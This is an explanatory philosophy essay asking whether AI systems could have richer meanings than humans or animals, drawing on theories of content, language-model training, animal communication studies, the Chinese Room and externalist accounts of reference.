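# Can artificial systems have richer meanings than humans and animals?

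## What it means for a state or a word to have content

In philosophy, the content of a word, sentence or thought is what it is about or what it means. People's thoughts have content and, on most accounts, so do the perceptions of many animals. People have long disputed whether anything in a computer has content, and language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have revived the dispute. If machines can have content, could they mean things that people and animals cannot think or say?

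A doctor who has examined a biopsy tells a colleague, "The tumour is malignant." A diagnostic program prints the same sentence after processing an image of the tissue, and a clerk who knows no English copies it, letter by letter, onto another form. The sounds and ink marks are vehicles, the physical items that carry content, and the content here is that a certain growth is cancerous. Vehicle and content can vary independently. The doctor could have expressed the same content in German, and the same words in another patient's file would concern a different growth. Vehicles don't have to be words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Mental Representation* treats a mental representation as a mental object with content, reference and truth conditions. A pattern of firing in the doctor's brain is the obvious candidate, and a list of numbers in the program's memory is a more doubtful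 one.

### Reference, sense and truth conditions

Reference is the relation between an expression and the thing in the world it picks out. When the doctor speaks, "the tumour" refers to one growth in one patient. The encyclopedia's entry *Theories of Meaning* (2010) gives the usual account of verb phrases, on which "is malignant" refers to a function, a rule that takes an object and returns a truth-value, "true" if the object is malignant and "false" otherwise. When the function is applied to the growth, it returns the truth-value of the doctor's sentence.

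Meaning must involve more than reference. W. V. Quine supposed that all animals with hearts ("cordates") have kidneys and all animals with kidneys ("renates") have hearts, so that the two words apply to exactly the same animals. A person could still believe the trivial claim that all cordates are cordates while having no opinion about the zoological claim that all cordates are renates. The German logician Gottlob Frege called this other part of meaning "sense". Two expressions with the same sense must have the same reference, but two expressions with the same reference can differ in sense. For example, "the tumour" and "the shadow on Tuesday's scan" may refer to the same growth without the doctor knowing it.

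A sentence's truth conditions are how the world must be for it to be true. Anyone who understands "the tumour is malignant" knows what would make it true, even before the biopsy results are in. Possible worlds semantics identifies a sentence's content with these conditions: the content is a function from every way the world might be to "true" or "false". This handles Quine's example, because there could have been animals with hearts and no kidneys. But "2 + 2 = 4" and "there are infinitely many primes" are both true however the world might be, so the theory assigns them the same content, yet a child can believe the first without ever having thought about the second. Russellian theories avoid this result by building contents out of the objects and properties that a sentence is about. The problem matters for comparing minds, because two systems may mean different things by sentences that are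 true in exactly the same circumstances.

### Intentionality, original and derived

Intentionality is the general property of being about something. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, offers "aboutness" as the nearest synonym. The term comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming at something, and has no special connection to intending to act. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in an article also titled *Intentionality*, point out that a belief can be about an iceberg, though the iceberg itself is not about anything.

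The relation between a thought and what it is about differs from ordinary physical relations. People have believed in Poseidon, though nobody can sit next to him. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, anyone who sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, but a woman can hope that Jones will marry her sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will. A doctor can also suspect a tumour where there is none, and her suspicion is then false. When a diagnostic program labels healthy tissue "malignant", it is less clear whether something in the machine is false in the same way or the device has merely malfunctioned.

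The clerk's copy shows that a vehicle can have content even if whoever produced it doesn't understand it. The copied sentence is about the tumour because people who read English use such marks to talk about tumours. This is derived content, which a thing has only because others use or interpret it. The doctor's thought appears to be different, since it is about the tumour whether or not anyone interprets it. Content that a system has in its own right is called original content.

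Dennett and Haugeland work through an argument that a program's content can only be derived. Suppose someone puts all the entries of an encyclopedia into a computer and turns the index into a question-answering system. According to the argument, the machine is still a tool, even if a naive user might think there was someone at the other end. Its answers are about Paris or the number 7 only because of what people do with them.

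Their second case is a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain physical state, and sometimes a metal slug does too. Accepting the slug is a mistake only because of the purposes of the machine's designers, owners and users. Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama, where for some years the quarter-balboa was struck from the same stock as the quarter and had the same effect on a standard vending machine. The same physical state now counts as correct when a balboa causes it and as a mistake when a quarter does, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Believers in original content conclude that the state never meant anything in its own right.

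Dennett and Haugeland are not persuaded that this generalises to every artefact. They call the thought behind it a persuasive theme but "not really an argument". The approach they find most promising denies that human mental states have a special, underived intentionality. If they are right, the program does not lack anything of this kind that the doctor has. The drinks machine is also an easy example. It learns nothing and has hardly any internal states, so only its users' purposes can determine what counts as an error. Users' purposes might play a smaller part in determining this for a system that has learned from millions of examples.

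### What makes a state mean what it does

Philosophers distinguish semantics, which states what the words of a language mean, from metasemantics, which explains why they mean it. In David Kaplan's example from Pig Latin, it is a semantic fact that "ohsnay" means snow, but the reason it means snow is a fact of history or sociology. *Theories of Meaning* compares this to the difference between describing a community's table manners and explaining how any set of rules comes to be a group's etiquette. The dispute about machines is mostly metasemantic. Everyone agrees about what "the tumour is malignant" means in English, but they disagree about whether anything about a program that prints the sentence gives its states or its printouts that content.

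Five answers to the metasemantic question have a bearing on machines:

- Causal theories, in the summary of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal theories of mental content* (2010), make thoughts of dogs about dogs because dogs cause them.
- Teleological theories, which PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content* outlines, appeal to biological function, so that a state is about whatever natural selection, or perhaps a machine's training, selected it to deal with.
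- According to conceptual role theories, "malignant" means what it does because of its connections with other concepts, such as "spreads", "benign" and "treat".
- Interpretationists, with Donald Davidson as their best-known forerunner, hold that a system means whatever the best overall interpretation of its behaviour would assign to it.
- Some philosophers tie content to conscious experience, either because they think that all original content depends on it or because they recognise a distinct phenomenal content, which a state has in virtue of what it is like to be in it.

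What gives human words their content may not be what gives a machine's words content. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever complain that existing theories are anthropocentric, because philosophers drew them from accidental features of human communication. They also hold that it is contingent which metasemantic theory is true of which language. In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund accepts part of this but objects that if some further fact settles which features fix meaning in a given language, we can ask what makes that fact decisive, and so on without end. He suggests instead that one general metasemantics has to be right about every possible language, while more specific theories describe particular languages. On this view, a theory that fits human speech perfectly may wrongly exclude machines, but we can't loosen it just enough to include a machine we favour.

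### How a language model works

The diagnostic program might simply print a stored sentence whenever a measurement passes a threshold. A language model produces its sentences differently, and *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the main steps.

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token in the input becomes a vector, a list of numbers. A given token always starts with the same vector, which successive layers of the network then revise according to context. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds to a token's vector a weighted combination of information from other tokens, with larger weights for the more relevant ones. In "the surgeon removed the tumour because it was malignant", the vector at "it" can thus take up information from "tumour". After the last layer, the model assigns each token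 in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The system picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments on a small open model with a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, vectors of 2,048 numbers and 16 layers. The model has about 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, and about 205 million of them are in the table of starting vectors.

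Those numbers get their values from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives an enormous quantity of text, often trillions of words, and computes at each point

P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the text continues with "malignant" and the model had given that word a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6. An algorithm then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. The outcome is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

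Developers make the model usable by training it further on sample conversations, and then on feedback such as human rankings of rival answers. The table of contents of *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of language models, shows how many stages training can now involve: pretraining, "midtraining", an extension to longer texts, finetuning on examples, tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring outputs more probable. In the experiments on the small model, the researchers first trained it on worked solutions to mathematical problems and then applied reinforcement learning.

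A language model could therefore have content in two places, the text it produces and the vectors inside it. The text consists of words that people already use, so it has at least derived content as soon as somebody reads it, just as the clerk's copy does. No community of speakers has conventions for the vectors, so if they have content, it must come from something other than a reader's knowledge of English.

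### Having content, comparing contents and performing well

Eklund studies how a machine's content compares with ours, and sets aside whether it has any. He grants that people can reasonably doubt whether AI systems use and understand language, but he mostly assumes that they do, and calls the issue "orthogonal" to how the meanings in their languages relate to the meanings in ours.

The procedure is legitimate because we can study a possible language without settling whether anyone uses it. David Lewis separated the description of possible languages, as abstract systems that pair symbols with aspects of the world, from the description of the facts that make one of these systems the language of a particular population. A logician can work out what a language could express before anyone speaks it. Similarly, Eklund can ask whether there might be languages with a logical structure unlike that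 of any human language, and leave open whether any machine has one.

Every conclusion about actual machines is therefore conditional. Cappelen and Dever speculate about what the language model GPT-3 might express "if it means anything by its outputs". Eklund remarks that AI systems make poor counterexamples to theories of meaning, since one can always reply that it is merely convenient to treat them as if they had contents. Davidson's Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of a person that comes into being by accident, is a better counterexample because it is so like us. Eklund also suggests that AI systems might be especially likely to have unfamiliar languages, because their minds would differ in structure from human minds, provided they have minds at all.

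If everything a machine means is derived from human use of words, it is hard to see how its sentences could mean more than humans can mean by them. Anyone who holds that machines could have richer meanings than humans therefore needs a source of content that is not wholly borrowed from humans. The question for each of the five metasemantic theories is whether it provides such a source.

Neither question is about how well a machine performs. A diagnostic program may find malignant tumours more reliably than any doctor without meaning anything by "malignant", let alone something richer than the doctor means. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in a table of all possible exchanges. John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules without understanding Chinese, makes a similar point. Millière and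 Buckner point out that language models are not lookup tables, since they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. But they still think that success on a task can be misleading evidence of the underlying ability. Failure is no more conclusive, because something unrelated to the ability may have caused it.

They also warn against the opposite inference, which they call the redescription fallacy, that a model trained to predict the next token does nothing but predict tokens and so cannot reason. This inference ignores the later stages of training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system came to do. How much performance counts for depends on the metasemantics. For an interpretationist, a machine's behaviour fixes what it means, whereas on a causal theory a machine could talk brilliantly about tumours and still refer to nothing if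 it lacked the right causal connection to them.

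## What makes one system's meanings richer than another's

Suppose a diagnostic program distinguishes two kinds of growth that pathologists have always grouped together, and that it means something by its labels. It then has a concept that pathologists lack. But a pathologist can say that a tumour would have been harmless if someone had found it earlier, and the program can't say anything about what would have happened. To decide which of them has richer meanings, we need to know in what respect to compare them and what counts as having more.

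### Dimensions of richness

The plainest way for one system's meanings to be richer than another's is for it to have more concepts. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a data-mining system that searches medical records, weather data and traffic logs to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It might settle on a disease that nobody has named. A closely related way is for the system to draw finer distinctions. A painter with forty words for shades of blue can report differences that the word "blue" leaves out.

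A system can also have richer meanings because it combines its concepts more freely. Someone who knows the words "growth", "lung" and "before" but can only say them one at a time can express far less than someone who can build sentences from them.

Languages differ in their logical categories too, the kinds of expression that do different jobs in a sentence, such as names, predicates and quantifiers ("every", "some"). A language without quantifiers might let a nurse say "She has recovered" of each patient in turn, but not "Every patient has recovered". A language might even have logical categories that no human language has. Eklund distinguishes such a language from one that merely has peculiar vocabulary. His example is Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which is true of green things observed before a certain future date and of blue things not observed before then. "Grue" is still a predicate,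 so adding it to a language doesn't change the language's structure.

Content can also come in formats other than sentences. A map of twenty towns shows the distance between every pair, 190 distances in all, and Cappelen and Dever point out that a map need not contain anything like a name or a predicate. Finally, if some systems have phenomenal content, one might have a wider variety of it than another.

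### Richness as containment

On any of these dimensions, one system is richer than another if it can express every content of the relevant kind that the other can, and at least one more. If E(A) is the set of contents that system A can express, A is richer than B when

E(B) ⊂ E(A),

where the inclusion is strict. To compare thoughts instead of words, we let E(A) be the set of contents that A can think.

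Cappelen and Dever suggest something close to this definition, that an AI's content might include ours and more, or that ours might include the AI's. But they compare single contents, such as the content of a painting and the content of a verbal description that captures part of what the painting shows. The definition above compares everything that two systems can express.

Suppose we describe a growth only by whether it is malignant, whether it is large, and whether it is painful. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible cases. We can treat a content as the set of cases in which it would be true. The content of "the growth is malignant" is then the set of the four malignant cases.

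A system that has the words "malignant" and "large", together with "and", "or" and "not", can't distinguish painful growths from painless ones, so the eight cases fall into four groups of two. A content includes or leaves out each group, so the system can express 2⁴ = 16 contents. These include the empty set ("malignant and not malignant", true in no case) and the full set ("malignant or not malignant", true in every case). If the system also had the word "painful", each group would split in two, and it could express 2⁸ = 256 contents, including the original 16. A system whose only descriptive word is "painful" can express four contents: painful, not painful, the empty set and the full set.

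| Descriptive words (plus "and", "or", "not") | Groups it can tell apart | Contents it can express |
|---|---|---|
| malignant, large | 4 | 16 |
| malignant, large, painful | 8 | 256 |
| painful | 2 | 4 |

The system with all three words is richer than each of the others. The system with "malignant" and "large" has four times as many contents as the system with just "painful", but neither is richer than the other because they share only the empty set and the full set.

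Richness is therefore a partial order. If A is richer than B and B is richer than C, then A is richer than C, but some pairs can't be ranked. Different dimensions can also give different rankings, as they do for the doctor and the program. So the question of which of two systems is richer overall may have no answer. We could get an answer by counting contents, but the system with 16 contents still can't report whether a growth hurts. We could also give more weight to the contents that matter for some purpose, but the ranking would then change with the purpose.

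The example also shows how much combining words adds. The two smaller systems can express 16 + 4 − 2 = 18 different contents between them. A single system with both vocabularies can express 256, including 238 that neither smaller system can express, such as "malignant but painless". Without "and", "or" and "not", the three descriptive words can express only three contents.

A new word may add no content. A word for growths that are malignant and large would save time, but a system that has "malignant" and "large" can already express the same content. Even "or" is dispensable, since "malignant or large" is true in the same cases as "not both not malignant and not large". Similarly, "grue" adds no content to a language that already has words for green, blue and times of observation. An unfamiliar category in a machine therefore makes its meanings richer than ours only if we can't define the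 category in our own terms. If we could define it, even with a million clauses that nobody could use in practice, the category would add no content.

The account so far treats contents as sets of cases, so, like possible worlds semantics, it can't distinguish two contents that are true in the same cases. This weakness matters most when comparing formats. If contents are sets of cases, a map and a long list of distances and bearings may have the same content, and the map is only more convenient. If we distinguish contents more finely, the map might express something that the list does not.

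### The honeybee dance

We can try the definition on real animals. A honeybee that has found food far from the hive dances in a figure of eight on the vertical comb, in the dark, wagging her tail and buzzing along the straight run. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* explains that the angle between the straight run and the vertical stands for the angle between the food and the sun. Longer runs stand for longer distances. *Decoding the Language of the Bee* (Frisch, 2018), an online copy of Karl von Frisch's lecture for his 1973 Nobel Prize, gives the wagging time as about half a second for food 200 metres away and about four seconds for food 4,500 metres away. Von Frisch could not fully rule out that the other bees were following smells, but later work has settled that they fly where the dance directs them.

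Schürch and Ratnieks (2015), in *The spatial information content of the honey bee waggle dance*, calculated how much a dance narrows down the location. They assumed that before the dance an observer knows only that the food lies within 14 kilometres, the longest foraging trip on record. In a sample of 100 dances, which pointed on average to a spot about 1,700 metres away, the remaining uncertainty about distance had a standard deviation of about 150 metres. The information in the dance is the difference between the uncertainty before and after it:

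I = H(before) − H(after) = 9.55 − 6.41 = 3.14 natural units, or 4.53 bits.

Direction adds 2.90 bits, bringing the total to 7.43 bits, about enough to pick out one of 170 equally likely places. This total is probably an upper limit, because an experienced forager already knows that most trips are much shorter than 14 kilometres.

We can't learn what a bee's dance is about from the number of bits it carries, since seven coin tosses yield almost as many. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) take the content of the dance to be a vector, a distance and a direction that define a location. This description may need refining, because the relation between distance and wagging time varies from one environment to another, according to *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects*. Bees measure distance by sight, so perhaps a dance indicates how much scenery will pass by on the way rather than a number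 of metres.

On either reading, English can express anything the bees' dance can. "Fly 1,700 metres, forty degrees to the left of the sun" has the truth conditions of one possible dance, or the nearest thing an instruction has to them, and a speaker could also describe an amount of passing scenery. But no bee can dance that a field was good last year. Bees can't even pass on everything they perceive. EBSCO's *Frisch Discovers That Bees Communicate Through Body Movements* notes that they recognise colours but cannot communicate them to each other. An animal's signals may thus be much poorer than its mental states, so we have to compare systems' signals and mental states separately.

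### Whether vervet alarm calls refer

Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Robert Seyfarth and his colleagues played recordings of the calls when no predator was around. According to their summary, quoted in *The Indexical Voice*, the monkeys ran into trees when they heard a leopard alarm, looked up for an eagle alarm and looked down for a snake alarm. These responses can make the calls seem like words for predators.

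Other researchers preferred the more cautious term "functional reference". As *Vervets revisited* (Price, Wadewitz and colleagues, 2015) recounts, a call has functional reference if animals give it specifically to one kind of stimulus and hearers respond to it as they would to the stimulus itself, even without other cues. The definition does not specify what goes on in the caller.

Price and colleagues then measured how specific the calls are. A statistical procedure using only acoustic features matched 98.7 per cent of 235 female alarm calls to the right predator. When they added similar-sounding calls that the monkeys make during fights, the figure fell to 71.4 per cent. Females also gave the snake call in fights with neighbouring groups, and the eagle call occurred in fights too. Only the call for leopards and other ground predators was clearly specific.

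Hearers seem to use context to resolve some of a call's ambiguity. Male vervets in South Africa bark at ground predators and also during clashes between groups. Deshpande, van de Waal and Zuberbühler (2023), in *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*, played a bark to each of eight females twice, once in calm conditions and once while her group was clashing with another some distance away. During a clash, the females spent less time looking towards the loudspeaker and less time on the alert. Whether the male had originally barked at a predator or at rivals made no detectable difference. The experiment was small, with eight animals and one recording of each kind. No female ran for cover in either condition, so the experiment gives better evidence about what draws a monkey's attention than about what the bark refers to.

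The eagle call might mean "eagle", "take cover" or "I'm frightened", and it may not mean the same thing to the caller and the hearer. Price and Fischer (2013), in *Meaning attribution in the West African green monkey*, describe a general consensus that animal callers and their hearers do not share a representational state. We can still compare the calls with human language, because English has a sentence for each of these meanings. If the call expresses fear without reporting it, English has "Aagh!". Cappelen and Dever make the same distinction between "ouch", which expresses pain, and "I am in pain", which reports it.

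As with the bees, vervets' signals are a poor guide to their minds. Price and colleagues stress that vervets can categorise predators, tell which group another monkey belongs to and recognise unreliable callers, even though they have few calls. Experimenters are only beginning to test whether hearing a call brings an object to mind. *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls* reports that alarm calls did so in one bonobo but food calls did not.

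### Combined calls in bonobos

According to *Systems Underlying Human and Old World Monkey Communication*, vervets are not known to combine their alarm calls to make new meanings. Some other monkeys do something similar. *Compositionality in animals and humans* gives the example of male Campbell's monkeys, which call "krak" for leopards and "krak-oo" for a wide range of disturbances.

In *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) made the stronger claim that bonobos, one of our closest relatives, combine calls in nontrivial ways. The University of Zurich's *Bonobos Combine Calls in Similar Ways to Human Language* explains the term with two phrases. A blond dancer is someone who is blond and a dancer, so linguists call the combination trivial: its meaning is the sum of its parts. "Bad dancer" is nontrivial because "bad" modifies "dancer",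 and a bad dancer need not be a bad person. The difference matters for richness because a speaker who couldn't form the phrase "blond dancer" could convey the same content in two utterances, but "He is bad. He is a dancer" doesn't mean "He is a bad dancer".

Mélissa Berthet spent five months recording wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For each of 735 observations of single calls or pairs of calls from 30 animals, she noted the presence or absence of up to 336 features of the situation, such as whether the caller was feeding and how others reacted. The team mapped the calls so that those from similar situations lay close together. Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language* reports that all seven common calls appeared in combinations, four combinations counted as compositional, and three of those were nontrivial. A "peep"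 seems to mean something like "I would like to" and a "whistle" something like "let's stay together". Bonobos use a peep followed by a whistle in delicate social situations such as sex and displays of dominance, but Berthet said the team did not yet know exactly what the combination means.

In *Structure without semantics*, Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026) argue that the data don't support the claim. They replaced the features with coin flips 10,000 times and repeated the central steps of the original analysis on each dataset. Although the coin flips contained no real differences, at least one comparison was significant in 34.5 per cent of the datasets, and in 84.3 per cent when the random data had gaps in the same places as the real data. They also shuffled the labels on the real observations, and in about 26 per cent of the shuffles the calls separated at least as well as they did under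 their true labels.

This seriously weakens the bonobo study, though the shuffling test also has a limitation. It measures how far all 26 types of call and combination separate across all the features at once, and features that have nothing to do with meaning could easily hide a few genuine combinations. It is still unclear whether bonobos combine meanings.

Better statistics alone would not settle the question. Klinedinst (2025), in *Compositionality in human and animal communication*, observes that Berthet and colleagues identify no general rule for deriving the meanings of their four combinations from the meanings of the parts. Bonobos might have learned each combination as a unit, much as English speakers learn idioms, or been born with it. Berthet and colleagues thought the combinations were unlikely to be idioms because their meanings are related to those of their parts. Klinedinst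 replies that we should expect the same relation if two calls that often occurred together had become a single compound.

A new combination would be a better test, because no animal can have memorised it. Japanese tits gather to mob a predator when they hear an alert call followed by a recruitment call. Toshitaka Suzuki and colleagues replaced the recruitment call with one from another species, the willow tit, and the birds responded in much the same way. But Klinedinst points out that European great tits respond to the mobbing calls of an American species whose range doesn't overlap with theirs. So the Japanese birds might have recognised an inherited acoustic pattern rather than applied a rule.

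In a test of this kind, Reboul, Claidière and colleagues (2025) trained baboons to match pictures by shape or colour, depending on a symbol (*Testing semantic compositionality in baboons (Papio papio) through relearning and generalization*). In three experiments, the baboons never applied the rule beyond the combinations they had memorised.

### What human language adds

Even if each of the 19 combinations in the bonobo data had its own meaning, there would be only 26 signals, including the seven single calls. Klinedinst identifies several properties that let human language express far more. It is systematic, so "bad" contributes the same meaning to "bad singer" as to "bad dancer". Speakers learn its words and can add new ones. Someone who hears a new word such as "grimmer" for a person who does something can work out what a bad grimmer would be. Human language is also recursive, meaning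 a rule can apply to its own output. Adding "great" to "grandmother" gives "great grandmother", adding it again gives "great great grandmother", and so on without end. Each extra "great" goes back one more generation, so there is no limit to the contents these phrases can express. Recursion doesn't always produce endless contents. The three-word system in the worked example can also keep adding "and", "or" and "not" forever, but its longer sentences only repeat the same 256 contents.

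People can also talk about what is absent or merely possible. The bee dance indicates a place out of sight, but normally one the dancer has just visited. A doctor can discuss a tumour her patient never had, or one that might appear in ten years.

Gareth Evans proposed a related requirement for thought, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). He held that anyone who can think that a is F must also have the conceptual resources to think that a is G, for every property G they have a conception of. For example, if you can think that Anna is ill and that Ben is tired, you must be able to think that Anna is tired and that Ben is ill. Evans made an exception for combinations that make no sense, such as a tired number.

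The honeybee dance satisfies a limited version of the generality constraint. A bee that can indicate nearby food to the north and distant food to the east can also indicate distant food to the north, but she can recombine little besides distance and direction. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among people, is a more impressive case. According to *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax*, he could respond differently to "put oil in tomato" and "put tomato in oil", though he seems to have struggled with more deeply nested structures. These partial successes may not be enough if the generality constraint is a strict condition on having concepts at all, but if generality comes in degrees, they place animals at different points on the dimension of free combination.

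### What animals may represent that people do not

Perception is harder to rank because some animals perceive in ways that people can't unaided. Chittka (2004) notes in *Dances as Windows into Insect Perception* that insects can see ultraviolet and polarised light. Many migrating birds detect the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, and bats find and identify insects by the structure of their echoes.

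However, people can represent things that they cannot sense. A hiker with a compass can say which way is magnetic north, and a physicist can say that the light overhead is polarised at thirty degrees to the horizon. But no human language had a word for polarisation until people discovered it, so for most of human history bees could probably represent something that people could not yet say. Whether human contents include those of bees can therefore depend on when we compare them, and on whether we count only the contents that people can express at that time or also those that they could come to express.

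The bat's echoes are a harder case. In principle, a table of numbers could record every detail the bat picks up from them, but nobody could produce or follow the table in the time the bat takes to catch a moth. If the bat also consciously experiences the moth, the table may leave that experience out.

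## Whether rules and borrowed words are enough for meaning

A machine's meanings can be richer than ours only if the machine means something at all. The Chinese Room is the best-known argument that computers understand nothing of what they print, however well they perform. The most promising replies appeal to something outside the machine to supply what its rules leave out. Earlier replies appealed to cameras and motors, and more recent ones appeal to the history of the words in its training text.

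### The Chinese Room and its replies

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story never mentions whether he ate it, but people can tell that he didn't. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had information about what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts concluded that the program literally understood the story.

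Searle imagines sitting in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules identify characters purely by their shapes and tell him which ones to hand out in response to which others. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, or that they take what he hands out as answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. They also give him stories and questions in English. To them, his answers look equally good in both languages, but he understands only the English.

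We can reconstruct the argument like this:

1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the right program.
3. The man in the room doesn't understand Chinese.
4. So running the right program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle counts the brain as a machine that thinks, so his conclusion is narrower than "machines can't think". He holds separately that the brain's causal powers produce intentionality, so anything else with intentionality would need equivalent powers. In later work he tied intentionality to consciousness. The argument is about whether anything in the room has original content, and it doesn't show that the answers have no content at all. The Chinese writing on a slip that leaves the room still means that the customer didn't eat the hamburger, just as the clerk's copy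 of a diagnosis means that a tumour is malignant.

Defenders of the systems reply reject premise 2. They say the man is only part of the system that runs the program, along with the rules, the stock of characters and the paper he calculates on, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the characters, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that the system wouldn't either, because it is just a part of him.

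That last step is not valid in general. A pianist's hand may fit inside a glove although the pianist doesn't. A defender of the reply could therefore say that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle responds that the two are nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". The only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it produces the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. He adds that if they were, many things that plainly have no mind would have one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* quotes his example of the stomach, which processes information at some level of description.

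The man's ignorance doesn't prove that nothing in the room understands Chinese, but the systems reply gives little reason to think anything does. A better reply would explain what connects the English word "hamburger" with hamburgers. An obvious suggestion is that the man has seen, ordered and eaten them.

The robot reply takes up this suggestion. Its defenders accept that a program shut up in a room doesn't understand Chinese, but hold that the same program could if it controlled a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answered by imagining the man inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some he hands out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this. He follows the same rules and understands no more than before. Searle also pointed out that defenders of the reply abandon the claim he was attacking, since they concede that following rules isn't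 enough for understanding.

This answer assumes that the man would have to know what the characters are about. On a causal theory of content, he wouldn't need to. If hamburgers in front of the camera regularly caused a certain character to arrive, that character might be about hamburgers regardless of what the man believed. The dispute is then about what connects a symbol with the world rather than what the man understands.

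### Symbol grounding and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. The problem is how a system's symbols can be about anything if it has only more symbols to explain them. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with a dictionary. Someone who knows no Chinese and looks up a word in a Chinese dictionary finds only more Chinese words, and looking those up eventually leads back to the same words. Harnad proposed connecting a basic stock of symbols to things through the senses. Not every word needs its own connection, because some can be learned from definitions. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a definition that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and she may then recognise the first zebra she sees.

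A language model that has trained only on text appears to be stuck inside the dictionary. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that such a model can't learn meaning at all. They treat meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that speakers use them to convey:

M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains each pair (e, i) in which the expression e can convey the intent i. Understanding an utterance means working back from e to i. Text supplies endless examples of e and none of i, so Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of it would enable a model to learn the pairs.

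Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is so good at detecting patterns that in time it can predict how B will reply to most of A's messages. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. As long as A only wants to chat, she notices nothing. When she invents a coconut catapult and sends B the instructions, the octopus can't build one, but it can get away with general praise. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to defend herself with a few sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, and Bender and Koller think it could not help her. In their view, its earlier messages seemed to make sense only because A made sense of them.

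This has held up poorly as a prediction about performance. Chatbots now give sensible answers to questions like A's, because their training text contains far more about bears and sticks than two islanders could send each other. But Bender and Koller's main claim is about meaning, and a model could give excellent advice about bears without its word "bear" referring to any animal. The weak point in their argument is the assumption that text is only a set of forms, because the people who wrote it used its words to refer to things.

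### Twin Earth and chains of names

Externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. *Language Models and Externalism* (Ostertag, 2025) retells Hilary Putnam's argument for it. Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is exactly like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and lakes is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Its inhabitants call this liquid "water" too. Before anyone on either planet has learned chemistry, a woman on Earth and her counterpart on Twin Earth believe the same things about what they call "water", yet her word refers to H₂O and her counterpart's refers to XYZ. The difference must lie in their surroundings. If this is right, we can't show that a machine's words refer to nothing just by examining the rules in the Chinese Room or the numbers in a language model.

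Saul Kripke developed a similar view of names. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) divide his account into three parts. First, an introductory event ties the name to something, as when parents name their baby. The name then passes along a chain of people. Finally, someone further down the chain uses it and refers to whatever it was tied to at the start. We can also introduce a name with a description, without pointing to anything. If we decide that "Alfred" will be the name of the first person to buy a certain book, it refers to that person even if we never find out who it is.

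Speakers on the chain can refer to someone while knowing very little about them. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb can still refer to Einstein. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives the example of a person who overhears a conversation about Botticelli and thinks Botticelli is a kind of pasta, but still refers to the painter when reporting what the others were talking about.

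In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) use cases like these to answer the grounding argument. Luke has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads a one-sentence article, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In fact Kurt Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, so he must be referring to Peano. Yet Luke has never met Peano, couldn't pick him out and has no true beliefs about him. His connection to Peano is the history of the name in the community he got it from.

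A language model also gets "Peano" from people who used it to refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen write that its inputs are "not just forms, but forms with particular histories of meaningful use". If a model belongs to the linguistic community, its "Peano" refers to Peano for the same reason that Luke's does. They contrast the model with Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a sentence. The trail has no connection with earlier uses of the words, whereas a model would have produced different words if people had written different ones.

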